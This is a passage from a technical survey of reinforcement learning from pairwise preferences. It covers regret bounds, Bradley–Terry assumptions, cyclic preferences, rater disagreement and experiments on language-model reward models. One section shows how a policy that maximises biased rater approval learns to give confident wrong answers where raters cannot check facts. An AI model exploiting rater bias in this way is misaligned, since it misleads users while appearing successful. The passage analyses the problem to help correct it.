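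Wang, Liu and Jin convert comparisons into numerical rewards so that an existing reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. The learner first records one reference trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, the learner checks whether all the reward functions that still fit the data give roughly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that value without asking a rater. Otherwise, raters compare τ with τ₀ many times, and the learner converts the fraction of comparisons that τ wins into a reward difference by inverting σ.

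The number of repetitions is of order κ²d/ε₀², where ε₀ is the allowed error. With d = 10, κ = 5 and ε₀ = 0.05, estimating a single reward takes about 100,000 answers to the same question.

Wang and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm this way for finite state spaces, but their raters compare single state–action pairs, so no credit assignment is needed. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) also compare single pairs in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, and solve their version of the problem in polynomial time, even for preferences that no reward function can express.

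The reduction also works with whole trajectories, but the fixed reference τ₀ is then a poor comparison point, because an improving policy soon produces trajectories preferred to τ₀ almost every time.

### Guarantees for whole trajectories

*Dueling RL*, by Pacchiano and colleagues, assumes that the reward is linear in a feature vector φ(τ) of the whole trajectory. This vector need not be a sum over steps, so the best action may depend on everything that happened before. The κd√T regret for known transitions does not mention H, but H can enter through the length of φ(τ), which may be H times the length of one step's features. With unknown transitions, the learner adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the regret becomes

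κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT)

up to logarithms. The learner has to search over all policies that depend on history. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are already about 10^210,000 deterministic ones. Rewards that add up over steps would shrink this set, but finding the two most different policies would still mean maximising a convex function, which ordinary planning methods cannot do.

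Wang and colleagues also give an optimistic algorithm for whole trajectories. It keeps every combination of reward function and transition model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. The algorithm needs fewer comparisons than their reduction, but they give no efficient way to find that policy.

Chen, Jia and colleagues allow general reward functions. When a trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and 1, they show that their learner needs at most on the order of CdH³/ε² trajectories, where C is the coverability of the process and d measures the size of the function classes. For each h in turn, the learner follows a new policy for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed one, which helps to separate the contributions of the steps. They also extend the guarantee to comparisons between trajectories.

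Instead of searching for an optimistic policy, the learner in Feng and Fu (2025), *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draws a value function from its posterior distribution in each round. It follows the best policy for that function and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. The paper states a regret of order κH√(dT log N), where N measures the size of the function class and d measures how often its predictions can be surprising. It sets κ to 2 for the logistic function σ, but 1/σ′ is at least 4 and reaches about e^H for the total rewards the paper allows.

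The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the error in the value function at each step separately, and comparisons don't reveal that error. In the two-step example, a short answer is worth 1 at the second step under reward A and 0.5 under reward B, and no comparison distinguishes the two rewards. The sum of squared errors can therefore grow by 0.25 per round, while the proof requires it to grow only logarithmically. These errors cancel in the totals, so a different argument might still give a regret bound, but the exponential lower bound of Chen, Jia and colleagues suggests that such a bound cannot hold in this generality.

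The table converts regret bounds into comparisons and leaves out constants and logarithms. The powers of H are not directly comparable because the papers scale rewards differently.

| Method | What raters compare | Largest total reward | Comparisons for a gap of ε | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Partial trajectories from one state | 1 | H²SA/ε² | Yes, with few states |
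| Wang and colleagues, reduction | Single state–action pairs | H | κ²H²S²A²/ε² | Yes, with few states |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known transitions | Whole trajectories | Depends on feature length | κ²d²/ε² | No |
| Wang and colleagues, optimistic, linear rewards | Whole trajectories | H | κ²H²d²/ε², plus a term for transitions | No |
| Feng and Fu (as stated) | Whole trajectories | H | κ²H²d log N/ε² | No, requires exact posterior draws |

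### When generating text is a bandit problem

A language model writes one token at a time, so a response is also a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is known exactly because the new state is the old state with that token added. Choosing a policy for tokens means choosing a distribution over complete responses. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) treats this setting as single-step RLHF, with one prompt and one whole response.

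If raters compare complete responses and the reward is linear in features of the complete response, the bandit theorems apply unchanged. The length of the response does not appear in them. The learner has no transitions to learn and does not have to choose between actions with random outcomes.

The sequence of tokens still matters for computation because the learner cannot list every possible response to find the best. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and responses of 500 tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible responses. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that deterministic transitions allow a simpler algorithm. The reward of a step is then the value of taking the action minus the value of the next state, so a value function alone predicts the total reward and the learner needs no separate reward model.

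Text generation becomes a sequential problem when something outside the model responds, such as a user, a search engine or a program that the model runs. The next state is then uncertain and depends on what the model did. Treating every turn as a separate prompt would undervalue a clarifying question, which may receive no reward itself but lead to a much better answer later.

### What a one-pass reward update would fix

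If the reward is linear in the trajectory features φ(τ), each comparison gives a feature difference z = φ(τ) − φ(τ′), and the one-pass update of Li, Qian and colleagues applies without change. The update's confidence set is valid however the learner chooses z. It could therefore replace the confidence set in the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues for known transitions, which is built by refitting on all past comparisons. For fixed bounds on the features and the parameter, this would also remove a factor of √κ from the regret.

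The learner would have to use the whole confidence set, not just the estimate. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that fits a reward first and then explores as if that reward were correct may never gather the data that would reveal the mistake.

The learner must estimate the transitions separately. With few states, it can count how often each action in each state led to each next state, which is already a one-pass method. With 100 states and four actions, it keeps 40,000 counts. When there are too many states to count, it needs a model with fewer parameters.

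Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation*, supply the nearest existing piece. They assume that

P(s′ | s, a) = exp(φ(s′ | s, a)ᵀθₕ) / Σ exp(φ(s″ | s, a)ᵀθₕ)

where the sum runs over the states s″ that the learner can reach from s by taking action a. With two reachable states this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the state that follows plays the part of the rater's choice. The estimator is the same second-order mirror descent update, with a separate parameter and matrix for each of the H steps. Over K episodes the regret is of order

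dH²√K + κd²H²

where κ is now the reciprocal of the smallest product of the probabilities of two reachable states. An earlier algorithm by Hwang and Oh had regret of order κdH²√K and refitted on all past episodes. The improvement in κ comes from a sharper analysis, since Li, Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound for a refitting method. With 50 features, ten reachable states and parameters of length at most 1, κ lies between 100 and about 5,500. The √K term becomes the larger one only after somewhere between 25 million and 75 billion episodes.

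The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward, so it does not cover preferences. The computation per episode does not grow with the number of past episodes, but it still includes planning backwards through the states, which is impossible when the state is an arbitrary piece of text.

Planning is also the main obstacle to combining the two one-pass estimates. Backward planning works when the quantity to maximise is a sum over steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues can add an uncertainty bonus at each step because the learner observes every transition separately. But the uncertainty about a reward difference, ‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖ in the Hₜ⁻¹ norm, depends on the whole pair of trajectories and is not a sum over steps.

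Separate reward bonuses for each step might never shrink. In the two-step example, moving 0.5 of reward from the second step to the first changes no comparison, so the reward for looking up stays uncertain even when the differences in total reward between trajectories are known exactly.

Thompson sampling might avoid this difficulty. It draws a parameter at random around the one-pass estimate. If the features of a sequence are the sum of the features of its steps, this parameter assigns an ordinary reward to each step, so backward planning can use it. Arbitrary shifts of reward between steps cancel in the sequence's total reward. The method would still need a regret proof that bounds the error in total reward instead of the error at each step.

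## The assumptions about raters and rewards

The theorems for single responses and for whole sequences describe raters in the same way: each answer is a random draw in which the first response wins with probability σ(zᵀθ*), for one fixed θ*. In the one-pass proof, this matters in the step that compares the probability a forecaster gave to each answer with the probability θ* gave to it. The expected ratio is 1 only if θ* gives the right probability. If θ* predicts a win with probability p* but raters choose the first response with probability q, the expected ratio is

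1 + (q − p*)(pₜ − p*) / (p*(1 − p*))

where pₜ is the forecaster's prediction. With p* = ½ and q = pₜ = ⅔, this is 1.11. The product of the ratios then has an expected value of about 38,000 after 100 such rounds, where the proof needs it to stay at 1 or below, and nothing guarantees that the confidence set contains θ*.

The assumptions about raters and rewards can fail if no reward function fits the raters' answers, the logistic curve has the wrong shape, the features are inadequate or change, or raters differ from one another.

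### Preferences that no reward fits

Suppose one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each two-to-one majority implies a reward difference of log 2, or about 0.69. These three differences add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a closed loop must add up to zero, so no reward function can match all three majorities.

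Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If they compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by about 17 percentage points, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the error. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the fit matches the other two pairs exactly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. The learner then always chooses A, even though raters usually prefer C to A.

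*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains the sizes of the majorities. If A beats B and B beats C, each by two to one, then A must beat C by four to one, or 80%, so a 70% majority for A over C would violate the model.

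They also prove that if at least three raters each hold a random ranking, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three raters, three responses and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. However, these cycles occur in the votes of a fixed panel. If a new rater with a random ranking answers each question, either response is equally likely to win, which equal rewards represent exactly. The theorem is therefore a warning about small panels, not a measure of how often real preferences are cyclic.

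Direct evidence on whether raters follow the Bradley–Terry model is limited. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite older studies of intransitive choice and note that fitted Bradley–Terry models predict only about 70% of answers correctly. The 70% figure is weak evidence against the model, because raters who follow it perfectly are also only 70% predictable when rewards differ by 0.85. They also trained a model, starting from Llama 3 8B, that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. It scored 94.8% on reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward trained on the same data, while the two scored about the same on ordinary chat. The gap on reasoning may just mean that errors are easier to spot when the answers are side by side.

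*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports cycles in the choices of language models, which often stand in for raters in experiments. A mixture of several consistent orderings can explain these cycles, as in the example with three kinds of rater. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation and corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles. The data then fit the model better, but if a cycle comes from a mixture of tastes, the correction overrides the preferences of one group of raters.

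### Learning a policy that no other policy beats

Ye and colleagues drop the reward altogether. Let P(x, a, a′) be the probability that raters prefer a to a′. Two policies play a game in which each tries to win the comparison:

J(π, π′) = E[P(x, a, a′)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The target is the Nash policy, which no opponent can beat more than half the time once the penalties are counted. In the cyclic example without penalties, this policy picks A, B and C with probability ⅓ each. Any policy that always gives the same response loses to some opponent two times in three. A policy is an ε-approximate Nash policy if it scores at least ½ − ε against every opponent.

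In their online method, one policy is the Nash policy for the current fit, and a second policy seeks the responses whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The learner collects T batches of m comparisons and refits on all of them after each batch. T is about twice the eluder coefficient, a close relative of the eluder dimension, and

m = 18T log(2TN/δ)/ε²

where N is the number of candidate preference functions. With T = 20, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 738,000 comparisons per batch and about 15 million in total. The theorem guarantees only that one of the T policies is good, so finding it takes further comparisons.

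A fixed log must cover more in the game than with a reward, where covering the best policy is enough. It must cover the Nash policy against every possible opponent, because any opponent missing from the data might beat that policy.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a more structured version, with

P(x, a, a′) = σ( φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′) )

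The matrix Θ is skew-symmetric (Θᵀ = −Θ), so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. Two features are enough to represent the cycle. If the feature vectors of A, B and C have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next with probability ⅔. The model also includes linear rewards as a special case if one feature is constant.

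Their greedy sampling method plays the Nash policy for the current fit against an exploration policy. The regret is the sum of the policy's shortfalls against its worst opponent. Up to logarithms, it is at most of order

min{ κd⁴/(τC), d²√(κT/C) }

where C measures how well the exploration policy covers the least covered direction. (They define κ as the smallest slope, so their κ is the reciprocal of the one used here.) The bound has no factor exponential in 1/τ, because the learner has access to an exploration policy that covers every direction.

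Since feature vectors have length at most 1, C cannot exceed 1/d. Under the √T bound, reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore takes at least κd⁵/ε² comparisons, compared with κd²/ε² for linear rewards. With ten features, allowing cycles multiplies the number of comparisons by 1,000, although one bound measures lost win probability and the other lost reward. If Θ has low rank, Lee, Hong and colleagues can reduce the dependence on d by exploring first and then committing to one policy, but the regret then grows at least as fast as √T.

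The one-pass update can also handle this model. The score is linear in the entries of Θ, so fitting Θ is logistic regression with d(d − 1)/2 features, one for each pair of original features. With 50 original features, there are 1,225 pairs, and the Hessian matrix takes 6 megabytes. With 4,096, it would take 281 terabytes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a related preference model, for use with language models, that represents each response by a latent vector. If training changes these vectors, the one-pass guarantee no longer applies.

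### The wrong link

Even if one reward explains every rater's preferences, the logistic function σ may not correctly convert reward differences into probabilities. Suppose raters lose concentration on one comparison in ten and pick at random. The better response then wins with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(w), which never exceeds 95%, however large the reward difference w is.

Suppose the true reward weights are θ* = (5, 3) for accuracy and brevity, and the responses in every comparison differ by one unit in just one of these features. Raters pick the more accurate response 94.4% of the time and the briefer one 90.7% of the time. A logistic fit to these rates gives weights of 2.82 and 2.28. If one new response has an extra unit of accuracy and another has an extra 1.5 units of brevity, the accurate response's true reward is higher by 0.5, but the brief response's fitted reward is higher by 0.6.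 More comparisons of the original kinds make the learner more certain of the wrong choice.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify what the fit converges to in such cases. The expected Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of

E[ KL( true probability ‖ fitted probability ) ]

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often they appear in the data. The learner therefore finds the reward whose predictions are closest to the truth on the pairs that raters actually compare. If the rule for choosing pairs changes, the target can change too. Including direct comparisons of accuracy against brevity in the example would pull the fit towards the right order.

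In a simulation with 16 items, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct. When the model was wrong, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the fitted reward came steadily closer to its target.

Pukdee and colleagues also say that the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. Developers can sometimes arrange this. A dataset made by editing each bad response into a good one strongly violates the condition, so the model may be wrong for it.

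The learner can repair the link in the example by including the random answers in the likelihood. Compared with attentive raters, this takes about 23% more comparisons when the responses are evenly matched and about ten times as many when their rewards differ by 5. In the second case, the rare choices of the worse response are mostly lapses and give little information about the reward. The corrected loss is also no longer convex, so neither the one-pass proof nor the usual guarantee for a refit applies.

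### Features that miss something or move

Raters may care about something that φ does not represent, such as whether a joke is original. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* analyses rewards that are only approximately linear. The gap then includes a constant term proportional to the mismatch, which more data does not remove. If a linear reward is within 0.1 of the true reward for every response, maximising it can lose up to 0.2 in true reward. The learner may do worse because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, it fits the pairs in its data and not all responses equally.

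Richer features reduce the mismatch, but the number of comparisons that suffices grows with d². Training the features is more attractive, but Li and colleagues list features that change over time as an open problem.

A one-pass learner's stored matrix H becomes outdated when the features change. H is a sum of terms σ′zzᵀ, each computed with the features in use when the comparison arrived. Suppose every comparison so far had z = (1, 0), and further training rotates the features by 10 degrees. With the new features, those comparisons would all have z = (0.98, 0.17), but the learner has discarded them and can't recompute H. The table shows the uncertainty ‖z‖_{H⁻¹} for a new pair with z = (1, 0), with λ = 1 and a slope of ¼.

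| Old comparisons | Uncertainty from the stored matrix | Uncertainty after recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.174 |

The stored matrix understates the uncertainty by more as the data accumulate, reaching a factor of 87 after a million comparisons. An active learner would not query this pair, and a pessimistic learner would penalize its estimate far too little for uncertainty.

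If the change multiplies every feature vector by a known invertible matrix A, the learner can correct for it without the old comparisons. It replaces θ by A^(−T)θ and the data part S of the matrix by ASAᵀ, which leaves all predictions and data-based uncertainties the same. But training a network does not usually change the features of all responses by a single linear map. When it doesn't, the learner must keep the text of the old comparisons and run it through the new network, which gives up the main benefit of the one-pass method.

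Alternatively, the learner can start again after each change. If the features change ten times at equal intervals, the final estimate uses a tenth of the data, so a given gap takes ten times as many comparisons. Forgetting gradually avoids discarding all the old data at once, but it limits accuracy. If the learner multiplies the data part of H by 0.999 each round, the old comparisons never carry more total weight than 1,000 new ones, so the uncertainty stops shrinking.

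The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to freeze the network and learn only the last layer. Pukdee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and a separate reward model to label the test pairs. The linear reward ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly when trained on the same dataset as the test pairs, and 74% to 78% when trained on the others. Frozen features can support a useful reward, but its accuracy depends considerably on which comparisons the learner sees.

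### Raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones. For a certain pair, the detailed answer is worth 2 more to the majority and 5 less to the minority. A randomly chosen rater picks it with probability

0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−5) = 0.531

The fit gives the detailed answer a small advantage of 0.12, so a policy that maximises reward always chooses it. Averaged over everyone, however, the detailed answer is worth 0.8 less than the brief one. The majority wins because a rater who cares a great deal still gives only one answer. (The average assumes that we can compare rewards between people, which their choices alone cannot justify.)

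A population in which everyone values the detailed answer 0.12 more would give the same answers to this question. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers cannot identify the mixture of tastes, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The paper presents this as a reason to model groups of raters explicitly. Asking each person the same question twice can at least reveal that there is a mixture, because people would repeat their first answer 87% of the time in the divided population, compared with 50% in the uniform one.

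If the learner knows each rater's group, it can keep a separate one-pass estimate for each group. The minority supplies 40% of the answers, so reaching a given accuracy for both groups takes 2.5 times as many comparisons as for a single population. The system must also know which group a user belongs to when it chooses a response.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, treat disagreement as error. In each round, M sources compare a sequence from the learner with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's sequence with some probability, and each source's own probability may differ from it. The sum of these differences over all T rounds is at most ω for each source. With linear rewards and known transitions, the regret, measured in lost win probability, is of order

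d√(T/M) + dω

up to logarithms. The first term gives an average of d/√(TM) per round, so it depends only on the total number of answers. The second does not shrink with more sources, and it can grow with T. Shi and colleagues prove that some dependence on ω is unavoidable. In their hard case, the ideal judge slightly prefers one of two options, but every source answers at random, so no learner can find out which is better.

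A small bias is enough for ω to matter. With four sources and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 50, ignoring d and constants. The second term is just as large if the sources are wrong by half a percentage point on average. A learner that pools all answers as if they were unbiased can do much worse, with regret of order ω√T, or 5,000 in this example. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons about which the learner is very uncertain, where a biased answer would do the most damage. Their method needs an upper limit on ω. If the true value is higher, only the trivial regret bound of T remains.

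This theory does not solve the problem of the divided population. If the ideal judge belongs to the majority, it picks the detailed answer 88% of the time, while a random rater picks it 53% of the time. The difference is 0.35 per comparison, so ω is 3,500 after 10,000 such comparisons and keeps growing in proportion to T. The bound on average regret therefore never falls towards zero. Shi and colleagues leave users with different legitimate goals to future work.

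Raters can also change their minds or receive new instructions. If their standards shift suddenly, a refit gives the old and new answers equal weight. The one-pass update gives more weight to recent comparisons, so it adapts faster, but the proof doesn't cover changing standards.

### Bounds that the learner has to guess

The one-pass method needs B and L before it starts because they determine its step size, regularisation, confidence radius and the ball of permitted parameters. A developer can compute L from the features or enforce it by rescaling all the features by the same factor. No one can check B directly because it bounds the length of the unknown θ*.

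If B is too small, the ball does not contain θ*. Let θ* = (3, 1) and B = 1, and suppose half the comparisons vary only the first feature, by one unit, and the other half vary only the second, also by one unit. The best fit inside the ball is about (0.90, 0.44), so the first weight is about twice the second instead of three times. For a pair with z = (0.4, −1), the first response has a true reward 0.2 higher than the second, but the fit gives the second a higher reward. As with the wrong link, more comparisons do not correct this.

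The theorem still holds if B is set too large, but κ increases. With L = 1, using B = 2.5 when B = 1 would be enough multiplies the number of comparisons sufficient under active collection by about 16, counting only the effect of κ.

A practical compromise is to run four one-pass learners side by side, with B = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each predicts every answer before learning from it, so the developer can compare their prediction losses without collecting extra data. This takes four times the computation and memory of a single learner. But the original guarantee doesn't cover choosing the learner that predicts best, because it holds only when B is large enough. The bilinear model has the same problem, since Lee, Hong and colleagues assume a known bound on the size of Θ.

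### What raters approve and what is good

All these repairs are meant to recover the preferences behind the raters' answers, but those preferences can be mistaken. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one. On 70% of prompts, raters can check the facts, and they value the correct answer 1 more. On the other 30% they cannot, and they value a confident wrong answer 1 more than a cautious correct one. The learner compares the two answers to each prompt n times and keeps the one that wins more often.

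| Comparisons per prompt | Wrong answer chosen, checkable prompts | Wrong answer chosen, other prompts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.41 |
| 11 | 5% | 95% | 0.32 |
| 101 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.30 |

More comparisons improve the policy overall, but they make it worse than guessing on prompts whose answers raters cannot check. The policy would still count as a complete success under the theorems, because its loss in the raters' own reward goes to zero.

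More generally, let the raters' reward be r + b, where r is the intended reward and b is the raters' bias. If the learned policy π̂ is within ε of the best possible value of r + b, its loss in r compared with the best policy π* is at most

ε + b(π̂) − b(π*)

where b(π) is the average bias towards the responses that π gives. Comparisons reduce only ε. A bias that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, so the harm comes from raters overrating some responses more than others. A policy trained to maximise r + b will tend to find exactly those responses.

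The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several such errors as common, including preferring fluent wrong answers and judging longer answers to be more helpful. The list does not show how often these errors happen.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured a related problem in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found that raters' inconsistencies tended systematically in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also overturn some close majorities, but we would not expect it to shift the averages in a consistent direction. The result suggests that inconsistent answers are not just random noise that more data would average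 out, though it does not establish which verdicts were right.

Consistency checks cannot detect every such problem. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater may be perfectly consistent, but the fitted reward will mix three goals.

They do not conclude that developers should abandon human feedback. They consider ratings reasonably sound when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions. Even a preference that someone constructs on the spot can be informative. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference for A over B if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts.

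A guarantee relative to the rater also helps separate errors in learning the rater's judgements from errors in the judgements themselves. If ε is known to be small and the policy still gives bad answers, the developer should improve the judgements instead of buying more of the same kind. The theorems apply to any rater whose answers follow the assumed model, including an expert or someone with a search engine and time to check the facts. In the example above, collecting ten times as many comparisons after the first 101 would leave the loss at 0.30, but giving raters the means to check 90% of prompts instead of 70% would reduce it to 0.10.

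## Tests on language models

The theorems assume fixed features and a learner that can compute each update exactly. Neither assumption holds when developers train a whole language model, so we need experiments to measure how much of the predicted sample efficiency remains.

Li and colleagues tested their update on reward models built from two open-weight language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The features come from the language model's last layer, and in the main tests the update changes only the reward weights on top of it. Most of the comparisons come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the version used here pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three at random. The higher-scoring answer is always labeled as preferred, whereas a Bradley–Terry rater would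 sometimes pick the worse one. A second dataset, Mixture2, combines UltraFeedback with several other preference collections.

### Accuracy and training time

For the passive test, Li and colleagues drew 30,000 comparisons at random and used them to train two reward models, one with the one-pass method and one by maximum likelihood. They ran the test with both language models on UltraFeedback and with Llama on Mixture2. Each time, the one-pass model reached a low loss sooner and predicted more of the held-out preferences correctly.

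Li and colleagues interpret this as better statistical efficiency, but their baseline used stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps on a few comparisons at a time, instead of the exact refit in the theory. The one-pass model may therefore have performed better because it had the better optimiser. This explanation is supported by a follow-up test in which they combined both methods with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The one-pass method stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin. They suggest that Adam already captures some of the curvature information that gave their method its advantage.

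In the active test, each method could train on only 6,400 comparisons, in batches of eight. The table shows total training time and accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback preferences.

| Reward update | Choice of comparisons | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood | Active | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s |
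| One-pass | Random | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass | Active | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |

One-pass training was clearly faster, by a factor of 3.3 with Llama and 3.5 with Qwen, and the reported variation in the times is at most a few percent. Any gain in accuracy is unclear. With Llama, the active one-pass method beat active maximum likelihood by 0.6 percentage points, which is within the combined margins of error. With Qwen, maximum likelihood on random comparisons was the most accurate method.

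Active choice did not reliably help either. It raised the one-pass method's result with Llama by 1.5 points, but changed the other three results by only −0.1 to +0.3 points.

These times also don't test the main computational claim, that a one-pass update takes a constant amount of computation while a refit takes more as the data grows. Testing it would require timings at several dataset sizes. Going through all the stored comparisons once after each of the 800 batches would take 2.6 million gradient evaluations, or 400 per comparison. Since the baseline took only about 3.4 times as long, either it did much less refitting or other work took up most of the time.

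### How the tested program differs from the proved one

The exact update needs the inverse of H̃, a d × d matrix. With 4,096 features this matrix fits easily in memory, but for all the weights of a billion-parameter model it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Li and colleagues therefore solve H̃v = g for v, where g is the gradient, without ever forming H̃. They use at most three steps of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of H̃ with vectors. Software can compute these products by differentiating the loss twice.

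There is a larger approximation in H̃ itself. The true matrix adds up the curvature of all past comparisons, but the learner has discarded them and cannot differentiate their losses. The program uses the curvature of the current loss alone and adds a damping term:

H̃ₜ ≈ ∇²ℓₜ(θₜ) + λₜI, with λₜ = 0.8 × min{1, f(t/T)}

where f is an increasing function. For a single comparison with fixed features, we can solve this exactly. The gradient is a multiple of z, and so is the result of multiplying it by the matrix, which gives

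θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ / (λₜ + σ′(zₜᵀθₜ)‖zₜ‖²)

This is an ordinary gradient step with an adjusted length. With a batch of eight comparisons, the program can rebalance the step among eight directions, but it keeps no record of which directions earlier comparisons covered. The growing damping term shortens later steps, as the true matrix would, but does so equally in every direction.

For example, suppose the two responses in each of 400 earlier comparisons differed only in accuracy, by one unit, and the responses in the next comparison differ by one unit in both accuracy and brevity. With λ = 1 and a slope of ¼, the true matrix has diagonal entries of 101 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. The exact update therefore changes the brevity weight 101 times as much as the accuracy weight. The tested update changes both by the same amount, even though the earlier comparisons already give a good estimate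 of the accuracy weight.

| Part of the method | In the theorems | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for the step | Exact inverse | At most three conjugate gradient steps |
| Curvature | Sum over all past comparisons | Current loss plus damping |
| Limit on the length of θ | Projection onto the ball | None |
| Active choice | Pair with the largest uncertainty | Highest and lowest predicted reward among sampled responses |
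| Second response in deployment | High reward plus uncertainty bonus | Another response from the top fraction by predicted reward |

The last two rows follow from the second. Without the accumulated matrix, the program has no confidence set and cannot compute the uncertainty of a pair. Li and colleagues pair the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards to get a diverse pair. But this rule also selects the pair whose outcome is most predictable under the reward model. If the predicted difference in reward is 5, an answer carries about 1/38 as much information as it would for an evenly matched pair with an equally long z. The responses may differ enough in their features to make up for this, but the rule includes no test of whether they do.

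The accuracy figures thus come from a fast, approximate variant of the algorithm with proven guarantees. They also measure how well the reward model predicts preferences, while the theorems for these two settings bound the quality of the final policy.

### A simulated deployment

For the deployment test, Li and colleagues split a set of prompts into 20 chunks and processed them in order. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, generated 64 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked pairs of them to compare. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the users. After each chunk, the program updated its own reward model and the policy.

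The test compared four ways of choosing the pair of responses: at random, the best two by predicted reward, the best and the worst, and the proposed rule, which pairs the best response with another good one. The proposed rule earned the highest cumulative reward whether the reward model was fitted with one-pass updates or by maximum likelihood. With the same selection rule, the two fitting methods performed about equally well. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the choice of responses, and the one-pass update did little harm.

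The two methods also performed about equally well when Li and colleagues trained all the weights of a 1-billion-parameter reward model instead of only its last layer. No theorem covers that case. In another test, they replaced the reward model with DPO. It beat the combination of random selection and maximum likelihood, but earned less reward than the methods that used both a reward model and Li and colleagues' selection rule.

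### Incremental training at Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* tests incremental updates on a larger system and trains the language model's own weights throughout. Asghari and colleagues compare four algorithms, all starting from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When the models change | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once all choices are in | Random |
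| Periodic | Model from the last retraining | Retrained from the start every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 choices | Random |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every 64 choices | Most uncertain of the sampled pairs |

The experiments used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for final evaluation, covering topics from writing to mathematics and coding. The simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It converted the rewards of two responses into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used that probability to draw a choice at random. The experiments measured success as the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's.

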